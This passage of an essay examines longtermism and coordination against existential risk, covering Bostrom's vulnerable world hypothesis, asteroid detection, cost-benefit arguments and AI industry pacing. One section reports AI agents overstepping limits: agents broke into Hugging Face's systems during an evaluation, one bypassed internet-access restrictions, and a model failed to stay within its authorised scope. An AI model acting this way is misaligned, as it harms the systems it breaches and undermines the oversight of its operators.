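These reviews mostly examine plans, procedures and examples of good practice, because nobody can yet observe the effects on people in 2100. A council could therefore get better reviews just by writing better documents, which is the weakness van Hoek predicts. There is no sign of the other problems van Hoek predicts, such as officials silencing critics or discouraging people from leaving. So far the Welsh law has been too weak, and similar offices elsewhere have been easy to remove or weaken. Israel's parliament let its commission for future generations lapse after one five-year term, and Hungary downgraded its commissioner to a deputy ombudsman.

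### Which part of the plan does the damage

A distant aim can't be the whole problem, since the Montreal Protocol has one and has gone well, while Soviet managers did great harm under monthly quotas. But a distant aim does slow correction when no intermediate results show whether the plan is working. The German foresters missed what was happening to the soil even though they had no secret police and didn't want to silence anyone.

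How bad the damage gets depends more on how concentrated power is than on how far ahead rulers plan. Soviet farmers knew that the state was taking too much grain, but they couldn't stop it. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to persuade one another, and each could choose how to meet the limits or withdraw. Most of the critics' argument is an objection to rulers whom nobody can contradict, and it applies as much to a dictator who cares only about this year's harvest as to one who cares about the year 3000.

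Irreversible commitments are a separate danger, and they weaken one of the standard defences of longtermist government. Barrett and Schmidt report an argument by Ludvig Beckman that today's governments do not rule over future people, because future people can repeal today's laws. This argument applies to a tax or a commissioner's office, but not to a surveillance system that later generations can't switch off.

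Yet a protection doesn't last long if every new government can cancel it, as the Israeli and Hungarian offices showed. The Montreal negotiators dealt with this problem by making the aim hard to abandon and the limits easy to tighten. They could do so because almost everyone wanted to keep the ozone layer, whereas people who disagree about what the distant future should look like share no such aim. Preventing human extinction comes closer, since nearly everyone wants it, but nobody can measure each year how close humanity is to extinction.

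## Existential risk and the limits of trial and error

The first limits in the Montreal Protocol were too weak, and the treaty succeeded because its members noticed and tightened them. People who want deliberate coordination against existential risk worry about mistakes that would leave nobody able to correct them. As Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002), we can't handle such dangers by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it. Somebody has to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it happens even once.

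Every mechanism behind evolved coordination depends on some people surviving to respond to failure. Traders avoid a partner who once cheated them, Balinese farmers copy the neighbour whose harvest went well, and groups with bad customs lose members to groups with better ones. After a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to respond in these ways.

Bostrom thinks our attitudes to risk come from experience with dangers that struck many times and left survivors, such as poisonous food, earthquakes, epidemics and wars. He thinks there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, apart from a very large asteroid or comet hitting Earth. Humanity's long survival limits how high the natural risks can be, but it is little evidence about the risk from engineered viruses.

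This argument is sound about the final mistake, but it doesn't show that people can learn nothing beforehand. How much they can learn varies greatly from one danger to another.

### Learning from disasters that stopped short

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. The two governments learned from the crisis without going to war. The next year they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and, together with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

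Suppose each such crisis has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If nobody learns from them, the chance of surviving ten crises is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. If each crisis frightens governments into halving the danger of the next one, the chance is about 90 per cent, and it stays close to that however many more crises follow. Learning from near misses helps a great deal, but it can't remove the danger of the first crisis.

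Near misses can also make people complacent. If people learned nothing from each crisis, their chance of surviving ten would be about 90 per cent with a 1 per cent risk in each, and about 60 per cent with a 5 per cent risk. Surviving all ten is therefore only about one and a half times as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the risk is 1 per cent rather than 5.

Smaller disasters can teach more than near misses because people can study the damage. Bostrom accepts that small meteors help astronomers estimate how often large ones strike, though he thinks most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

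People don't always act on what a disaster shows them. In *Is humanity doomed because we can't plan for the long term?* (Dunbar, Zebrowski and Olsson, 2020), the sustainability scientist Per Olsson compares two regions hit by the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. In Aceh, Indonesia, the government and separatists made peace afterwards, while in Sri Lanka the civil war intensified. Chris Zebrowski, who studies emergency planning, adds that a British government exercise in 2016 showed that the country couldn't cope with a large public health emergency. Ministers knew the danger and what preparing for it would require, but didn't invest enough before Covid-19 arrived.

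### How much the risk estimates are worth

A fatal mistake would be final, but that does not make one likely. Bostrom reported in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. In one informal poll, mainly of academics who worked on global catastrophes, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century.

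The agreement between these numbers is weak evidence that they are right, because the Stern Review assumed its figure in order to calculate a discount rate, and the people in the poll may not have been typical of experts. Bostrom says such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be much higher or lower. Eminent people have also been badly wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to shape early American nuclear strategy, reportedly said it was absolutely certain that a nuclear war would happen and kill everyone.

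Bostrom replies that ignorance is no reason to feel safe. If we can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, we have reason to stay out even if it turns out to be empty. He also points out that a very low estimate of risk may rest on a faulty analysis. Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will cause a disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis contains a crucial flaw, in which case the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what they calculated.

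One such flaw affected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands. American physicists expected the bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion.

But this reasoning works best for tiny estimates, which have far more room to rise than to fall. An estimate of 19 per cent could easily be too high, and someone who distrusts the analysis behind it might reasonably lower it. The reasoning can also make almost any imagined danger seem to justify a large budget. Bostrom himself warns that people could use speculative risks to excuse aggression, expand oppressive security agencies or restrict civil liberties, which could increase existential risk overall.

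An essay published by IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, doubts the whole category of existential risk. It argues that humans aren't powerful enough to create a weapon that would kill everyone, and that they are strong enough to recover from the errors of ordinary science. The claim about weapons may well be true of every weapon so far, but it is also a prediction about weapons nobody has invented yet, so it is no better grounded than the estimates the essay opposes.

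### Why nobody pays alone

Suppose ten equal countries face a common danger. Removing it would cost 5 and be worth 10 in total, or 1 to each country, no matter who paid.

| Who pays | Net gain of each country that pays | Net gain of each country that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0 |
| One country | −4 | 1 |
| Nine countries, equally | 0.44 | 1 |
| All ten, equally | 0.5 | – |

No country will pay alone, although all ten would be better off sharing the cost than doing nothing. Each would like the other nine to pay. The ten could agree to go ahead only if everyone signs, so that a country that refused would lose its gain of 0.5. But the other nine might go ahead anyway, because they would still gain. The remaining countries would gain nothing by continuing only once five had refused.

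The result changes if the countries are unequal. If one of them receives 6 of the 10, it gains 1 by paying the whole cost, and the others are protected for free. A danger that one rich country can afford to remove may therefore need no treaty.

The number of countries that have to help also matters. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that some public goods depend on the best single effort, some on the sum of all efforts and some on the weakest. Bostrom gives examples that fit these types. Any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole world. Managing the climate may require most industrial countries to take part. Giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to take part, because a single defector could undo what the rest had achieved. If 190 governments each had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping such an agreement,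 the chance that all would keep it would be only about 15 per cent.

Later generations make the shortfall worse. Suppose that prevention costs 20 and is worth 10 to people now alive and 90 to people not yet born. It would produce a net gain of 80, but the living would lose 10 even if they shared the cost perfectly. A world government that served only its present citizens would reject it. Bostrom says that future people would gladly pay their share, but they cannot bargain with the living. Governments can pass some of the cost forward by borrowing, though not to people thousands of years away. Whether the living ought to accept this loss depends on what they owe to future people.

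### Cultural evolution at the scale of the planet

Short-termists trust cultural evolution to produce useful rules. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) argues that cultural selection between groups may prevent humanity from solving global problems.

They describe a ratchet in which a group develops a better way to extract resources, such as irrigation or mechanised farming. The group then grows, spreads and accumulates further techniques, which let it extract more. Rules for managing the resource tend to come later, because a group can't manage a problem on a scale it hasn't yet reached. For example, whaling ships let societies expand, and governments agreed on limits only after whale numbers fell.

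Trial and error worked while there was always somewhere else to go. Now human activity affects the whole planet, and Waring and colleagues think that looking after it will probably require global rules and technology. But selection between groups needs a population of groups, so that some can fail while others spread. There is at most one planet-wide society, and Waring and colleagues estimate that our species doesn't have the population structure to evolve such global traits. Meanwhile, selection continues among nations and companies, favouring those that compete well for resources.

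In *Evolution might stop humans from solving climate change, researchers say*, a University of Maine report, Wolf (2024) describes two patterns that the team found in past environmental protection. Sustainable systems usually spread only after groups had struggled or failed to maintain a resource. In 1990, for instance, the United States restricted the emissions that cause acid rain, after many lakes and rivers in the north-east had become acidic. Strong systems also tended to address problems within existing societies rather than between them.

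Both patterns weaken the case for expecting evolved coordination to prevent extinction, because people usually learn too late and cooperation tends to stop at national borders. But the theory is new, and Wolf says researchers still need to test it. Wolf also finds grounds for hope in two exceptions to the second pattern, the Montreal Protocol and the moratorium on commercial whaling.

Those exceptions also show that blind selection isn't the only way cultures change. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* accepts that humans have evolved to exploit resources for short-term gain, but argues that deliberate innovation and policy have been important since the Pleistocene and that people need them to escape the effects of natural selection. If so, people may still be able to arrange global cooperation, even though Waring and colleagues have found a reason why it won't arise by itself.

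### Are people psychologically unfit for their own powers?

In *Unfit for the future*, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) trace the problem to individual psychology. They argue that human morality developed in groups of no more than about 150 people with primitive tools. We care most about the near future and a small circle of family and friends. We feel more responsible for harm we cause than for harm we fail to prevent, and less responsible when many others contribute. These attitudes once protected people from their neighbours, but they give little protection against climate change, to which each of billions of people adds an undetectable amount.

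Technology makes this more dangerous because harming is easier than helping. In a later article, *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu note that almost any driver could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, while hardly anyone could save as many. Harming is easier because a body or an ecosystem needs many parts to work together, and damage to one part can stop the whole. Persson and Savulescu accept William MacAskill's observation that people seldom cause harm for its own sake, but reply that someone pursuing power or wealth could still cause a catastrophe as a side effect or by mistake.

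They don't expect democracy to correct these biases. Under the jury theorem, if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, the majority of a large group will almost always be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If a shared bias lowers each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority's chance of being right falls to about 2 per cent.

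Savulescu and Persson conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, the strengthening of altruism and the sense of justice through education and perhaps drugs or genetic changes. They admit that the biomedical research has barely begun and might never succeed. They also admit that the people who would have to develop and choose the enhancements are those whose morality is supposedly inadequate.

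Other writers put less of the blame on human nature. Robin Dunbar, an evolutionary psychologist, agrees that short-term thinking is partly built in, but thinks much of the problem comes from the size of modern societies. He recommends more self-government by local communities within larger federations, which resembles Ostrom's nested groups. Zebrowski thinks people learn short-termism from elections and shareholders. He points to Canada's 202-kilometre Rideau Canal, which opened in 1832 as a supply route in case of another war with the Americans. The canal was expensive and the war never came, but the government had been willing to pay for protection against an uncertain threat.

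The canal is a good counterexample to the claim that people can't prepare, but a weaker one for existential risk, because its builders were preparing for a familiar enemy. They had fought the Americans less than twenty years earlier.

*The Ultrasocial Origin of Our Existential Crisis*, a book chapter on the human economy, attributes the crisis to farming. It argues that once societies began to produce surplus food, they came to resemble ant colonies, where the colony's needs take precedence over the individual's. As evidence that greed isn't part of human nature, it says that earlier hunter-gatherers lived equitably and without destabilising their habitats. The claim about habitats is doubtful, because Waring and colleagues say that the spread of modern humans led to the extinction of numerous large mammals, long before anyone farmed.

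If Savulescu and Persson are right that moral enhancement is necessary, the short-termist cannot rely on ordinary motives, even in good institutions. But governments eradicated smallpox and phased out CFCs without moral enhancement, so the claim seems too strong. People with limited sympathies can still agree to rules that make it in their interest to do what is necessary.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

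Even good rules might not protect us from some dangers, because one person who broke them could do enormous harm. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

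Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but any bright physics student would soon have worked out the method. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces of it would have remained everywhere. If even a few people in each country had wanted to destroy a city, many cities would have been destroyed.

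The hypothesis says that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
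3. People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Most people would survive the mildest disasters that meet this definition, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatened extinction. The survivors could learn from such a disaster, but this might not help much if the dangerous knowledge remained.

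Making people better behaved would reduce the risk less than one might expect. Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon if they could. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, so suppose that the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on for each order of magnitude. The chance that 8,000 are enough is then proportional to log 8,000, or 3.9. Halving the number of attackers lowers this to log 4,000, or 3.6, which reduces the risk by only about 8 per cent. Bostrom gives a range of 5 to 10 per cent. This is a serious problem for moral enhancement, which would have to reach almost everyone to prevent such attacks.

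### The danger in the remedy

Bostrom argues that a general defence would require far stronger policing within states and governance between them. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can send the police or a drone. Bostrom reckons that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year. He thinks the system might have to exist before the dangerous invention appears, since it would take years to build and there might be only hours or days of warning.

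Bostrom says the hypothesis gives us a reason to build the system, which we must weigh against the drawbacks, but he doesn't claim that the world should build it. A despotic government could use the system to make rebellion impossible. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that a better way was possible. Even a system that its owners kept switched off would be what Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He had already written in 2013 that control strong enough to monitor the whole world could create existential risks of its own.

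If the chance that someone permanently captures the system is 0.1 per cent a year, it rises to about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If no technology ever makes the original danger harmless, people can't safely switch the system off, so the risk of capture continues. Longtermists should take this risk especially seriously, because a permanent tyranny would count as an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's own definition.

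*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an online essay, argues that a powerful global government would probably increase existential risk overall. In the comments, the author adds that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good even if we knew that a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, was coming. The author also says that vaccines, masks and other protection that individuals can use themselves could reduce the danger of an engineered pandemic without a panopticon. One commenter called the essay one-sided and thought it contained some major errors. The essay's case is strongest for threats that can be defended against. Bostrom's example of cheap nuclear weapons is frightening because there may be no defence against them.

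Narrower measures avoid much of this danger. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who work with dangerous organisms. These measures wouldn't stop every black ball, but they might delay the misuse of some new technologies for several years, while only specialists can use those technologies. The measures are also easy to reverse if they do more harm than good.

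### Looking for asteroids

Asteroid impact is one of the few existential risks that people have made a deliberate effort to address, with results they can measure. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. In 1998 NASA, the American space agency, undertook to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It had passed that figure by 2011, a little late. For much of that period it spent only about $4 million a year on the search.

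Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across hits the Earth in about one century out of 6,000. Astronomers had by then found about 95 per cent of these asteroids, and none was due to hit in the next hundred years. The remaining risk came from the 5 per cent they hadn't found, so Ord put the chance for the coming century at 1 in 120,000. The search lowered the estimated risk without moving any asteroids, and it would probably have given decades of warning if one had been heading for the Earth.

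In September 2022 NASA tested a way to move an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is about 160 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid. The impact shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour.

Asteroid-detection programmes didn't need a world government or a society devoted to the distant future. One rich country could do most of the work, as in the example where a single country receives most of the benefit. Small impacts, craters and a comet's collision with Jupiter provided evidence of the danger without causing human extinction, and astronomers could count the asteroids they found each year.

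Even so, attention faded as the goal became more expensive. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020. By 2025 NASA had found fewer than half of these asteroids, partly because for many years it lacked the money for a suitable space telescope.

Deflecting asteroids is less safe than detecting them. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. They thought misuse might be the greater risk, since dangerous asteroids are rare. Governments can put off that problem by searching first and building a full deflection system only if they find a dangerous asteroid.

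But asteroids are a fairly easy case, because the risk was already very low and no company or army loses anything when astronomers find one. Bostrom worries that money for existential risk will go mainly to minor risks like this one, which established scientists know how to study.

### Asking rivals to slow down together

Artificial intelligence is a harder case, because a developer that holds back may lose customers to one that doesn't. In 2002 Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of human extinction. People still dispute how likely that is, but in 2026 several companies building the most capable systems said the industry should pace itself.

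A new version of Anthropic's safety policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the AI company's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing alone is expensive and may not make anyone safer if a rival is about to build the same system. But every company in a close race can give that reason, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

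On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (Reuters, 2026).

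On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, another Associated Press report from the same week, describes Trump as having no wish to slow the industry.

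So far the companies have found it easiest to agree on inspection, which is a relatively small sacrifice for them. Slowing down would be a much larger one, and Anthropic did not commit to it when it committed to evaluators. The example of the ten countries would lead us to expect this, but the September proposals are only weeks old, so it is too early to say that they have failed.

Companies have also paused on their own after accidents. During a security evaluation in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused more of its work after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access. It then shelved a model planned for October because the model did not reliably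 stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A short-termist can fairly count these pauses as trial and error. OpenAI had immediate reasons to stop, and it didn't need a theory about the distant future or its rivals' permission. But lessons from systems that people could still contain may not apply to much more capable ones. The pauses also bound only OpenAI, so other companies could keep working.

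Joint restraint has its own dangers. Companies that agree to slow down together can look much like a cartel, and the leading ones gain if the agreement keeps newcomers out. An agreement among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese ones. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced systems. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the next exchange was due by November.

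## Whether present self-interest is enough

OpenAI's managers paused training after their own agents had broken into another company, and they did not need to care about the distant future to do so. This suggests the middle position that humanity needs deliberate coordination against existential risk, but that people who care only about themselves, their families and their contemporaries already have enough reason to coordinate.

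In an essay for Nonzero, Robert Wright argues that short-termists, who care about their families down to grandchildren, nieces and nephews, could manage even existential threats if they pursued their interests wisely. A nuclear war or an engineered pathogen could strike within a decade or two, so anyone with children has a motive to prevent it.

Wright admits that people are failing even to act on their present self-interest. He cites Joan Rohlfing, head of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, who put the chance of a catastrophic nuclear event this century at 40 per cent and complained that little money or thought goes into preventing one. People also keep starting wars, which hurt them straight away. Wright doubts that anyone who ignores a threat to their own children will respond to news that it also threatens people in 2323. He suspects that such talk makes a near danger seem remote.

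Wright blames the neglect of these dangers on hostility within and between nations, which absorbs attention and makes cooperation look hopeless. But people could neglect them without being foolish or hostile. Because safety is a public good, nobody gains much by working for it alone, so a society of shrewd individuals could still go undefended. Wright's claim holds only if "wisely" includes the harder task of finding ways to act together.

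### What safety is worth to people now alive

Reducing the risk of a catastrophe can be worth trillions of dollars to a government that considers only its present citizens. Suppose that 330 million people face a risk of dying in a single disaster, and that a programme cuts that risk by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the programme would save 330,000 lives, which are worth $3.3 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million.

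The $10 million is a "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people pay for smoke alarms or the extra pay they demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

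Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, make this calculation for the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. For the next hundred years they take Toby Ord's estimates of a 10 per cent risk from artificial intelligence, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give

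1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent,

or about 1.85 per cent a decade if the risk stays constant. Each American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their programme would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of it would go on biological threats, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks waste water for new pathogens. Nuclear safety and AI safety would get up to $10 billion each. They first test the programme on deliberately cautious assumptions:

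| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's risk of death (at least 5/9 of that) | 0.055 percentage points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Share that goes to Americans already alive (about 80 per cent) | $517 billion |

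The programme passes a cost-benefit test even if future generations count for nothing. It costs each American about $120 a year and lowers their chance of dying this decade by about 1 in 1,800. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are about $8 trillion, or about twenty times the cost.

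The assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest part of the argument. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On the cautious assumptions, the benefits to living Americans cover the programme's cost if it cuts the risk by about 0.08 points. That is only 4 per cent of the decade's risk if Ord is right, but about 40 per cent if the true risk is a tenth of his estimate. So the argument works even if the risk estimates are inaccurate, as long as they aren't far too high.

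The case for the pandemic measures is more secure, because it can rest on Covid-19 alone. One estimate put the pandemic's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, cutting the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

Self-interest also supports cooperation between governments. On the cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost the United States more than the country gained, but several countries could profitably share the cost. Someone would still have to persuade them, because Shulman and Thornley expect politicians to neglect the problem for the same reason that individuals do. They suggest that longtermists, who are willing to make sacrifices for others, should do the campaigning. On their account, present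 interests are enough to justify the policy, but people with wider concerns may be needed to get it adopted.

### Does longtermism ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley see a role for longtermists, but they don't want governments to adopt the best-known longtermist argument, which treats the loss of a vast number of future lives as overwhelmingly bad. They think it goes too far, because it would justify almost any sacrifice by the living for a tiny reduction in the risk of that loss. A government could pay scientists large salaries to give up slightly risky research, or build colonies deep underground whose residents are permanently cut off from everyone else, and fund this by cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Voters would throw such a government out, so the argument can't guide policy in a democracy.

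They also think that policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist policy, because the most effective measures are cheap enough to pass a cost-benefit test and later measures have less risk left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1 per cent. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces the overall risk by half a percentage point. Early detection that then halves the second chance reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

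This is plausible for pandemics, but "almost as much" covers all the risks together, and AI accounts for more than half of the total in Ord's estimates. The claim is probably right if inexpensive safety research turns out to work. But if the only effective remedy is to delay a very profitable technology for decades, a strong longtermist policy could reduce the risk far more than present self-interest would, and people alive today would give up a great deal for it.

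In a forum comment, Ord rejected the charge of overshooting. He pointed out that people who think everyone matters equally, wherever they were born, don't usually conclude that a government may impose unlimited sacrifices on its citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist can accept the same limits and also consider what voters will tolerate. Some people dread extinction for reasons that don't depend on the number of future lives, such as not wanting to be the generation that breaks a chain of 10,000 others. Ord's own proposals are moderate. In *The Precipice* he suggested that the world should spend at least a hundred times more on reducing existential risk, which would be more than it spends on ice cream, and perhaps 1 per cent of its output in the longer term.

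*Longtermism and its limits* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, similarly treats duties to fellow citizens as limits on longtermism rather than counterexamples to it.

One of the chapter's two authors replied to Ord that they were criticising only the argument from vast numbers. Other longtermist arguments may not demand too much, but a finance ministry can't use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to be worth funding. That complaint is fair, though it is a practical one. Ord seems right that longtermism doesn't entail extreme policies. But the limits that prevent them come from other parts of morality, so a government would still need to know where those limits lie.

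The two sides' budgets are also less alike than Ord suggested. He compared the $400 billion with 2 per cent of one year's American output, but that sum covers ten years, so it comes to about 0.2 per cent a year. His longer-term target is five times that share.

### Does the far future change any decisions?

Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, argues that longtermism is mostly unnecessary in practice because longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do. He cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If such a system might be lethal, his readers are themselves at risk and don't need a view about the year 30,000 to object to it.

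Alexander has to invent a case in which longtermists disagree with people who count only the living. In his example, poverty is a tenth as bad as death, and we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill ten billion. To someone who counts only the living, either choice is worth 100 million lives. A longtermist would choose to try to prevent the war, because the war would also stop future generations from existing. Alexander doubts that anyone will face such a neat choice.

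Matthew Yglesias makes a similar case in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* If someone working on mosquito nets discovered a malaria parasite that was likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes, she would have to convince people that it existed but wouldn't need to convert them to her philosophy. On this view, disagreements about AI are mainly about how dangerous it is.

Lundgren and Kudlek (2024), in *What we owe (to) the present*, turn this into an objection to strong longtermism by questioning whether the far future can be a "difference-maker", something that changes which act is right. Tristan D (2024), summarising their argument in *Is the Far Future Irrelevant for Moral Decision-Making*, reports two of their examples, slavery and existential risk. Abolitionists could see that slavery was wrong without considering anyone a thousand years ahead, and the danger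 existential risk poses to the present and the next few generations is reason enough to act on it. If considering the far future did change which act is right, Lundgren and Kudlek argue, it could permit or even require us to harm people alive now, which most of us would find repugnant.

In the discussion below that summary, Ord replied that if longtermism and ordinary morality recommend the same things, the overlap is no more an objection to one than to the other. He added that followers of ordinary morality have almost always neglected existential risk. Lundgren answered that he and Kudlek don't deny that we can do good for the future. They argue that we can recognise such acts as good without looking that far ahead.

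But knowing that something is good isn't enough to decide how much to spend on it. Yglesias reports that Eli Lifland, who tested the argument, concluded that people have to count future generations to justify *prioritising* existential risk. Yglesias finds the idea of prioritising a little artificial, partly because new donations for catastrophic risk had come on top of spending on global health instead of replacing it.

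Lifland's point looks stronger when the two kinds of spending compete. Shulman and Thornley's programme would prevent at least five million expected deaths worldwide for $400 billion, or up to $80,000 per life. If it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life. Alexander assumes that the charities GiveWell recommends can save 7,000 lives for $30 million, or about $4,300 each. The programme is a bargain for an American protecting herself, but a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive would do better to buy mosquito nets, unless the best parts of the programme are much cheaper than the average, which they may well be. A commenter in the discussion of Lundgren and Kudlek described an analysis by Laura Duffy that counted less than 200 years of benefits and found some work on existential risk competitive with mosquito nets. For a donor who cares equally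 about everyone now alive, the two options are close enough that counting future people could change which is better.

William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he thought the agreement between the two camps was fragile, because if AI progress slowed and the near-term danger shrank, people who had joined the cause out of fear for their own lives would have no reason to stay. He also mentioned polling in which messages about people's grandchildren and humanity's long-term future were well received, while AI came near the bottom of a list of risks that people wanted governments to prepare for. This is some evidence against Wright's worry that talking about the future puts people off, though people who approve of a message may not be willing to pay for what it recommends.

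### Richer people buy more safety

Short-termists can also hope that safety will improve as people grow richer. Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested in *Existential risk and growth* that we may be living in a "time of perils", when humanity has technology powerful enough to destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. He later developed the idea with the economist Philip Trammell.

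In the model of Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, technology at a given time allows people to consume at most A. They actually consume a share x of this and give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for disease detection. The risk of catastrophe at that time is

δ = kA<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>,

where k is a constant. Better technology raises the risk, and so does choosing a higher x. They assume that β is greater than α, so that a society could keep its consumption steady, spend all further growth on safety, and become safer.

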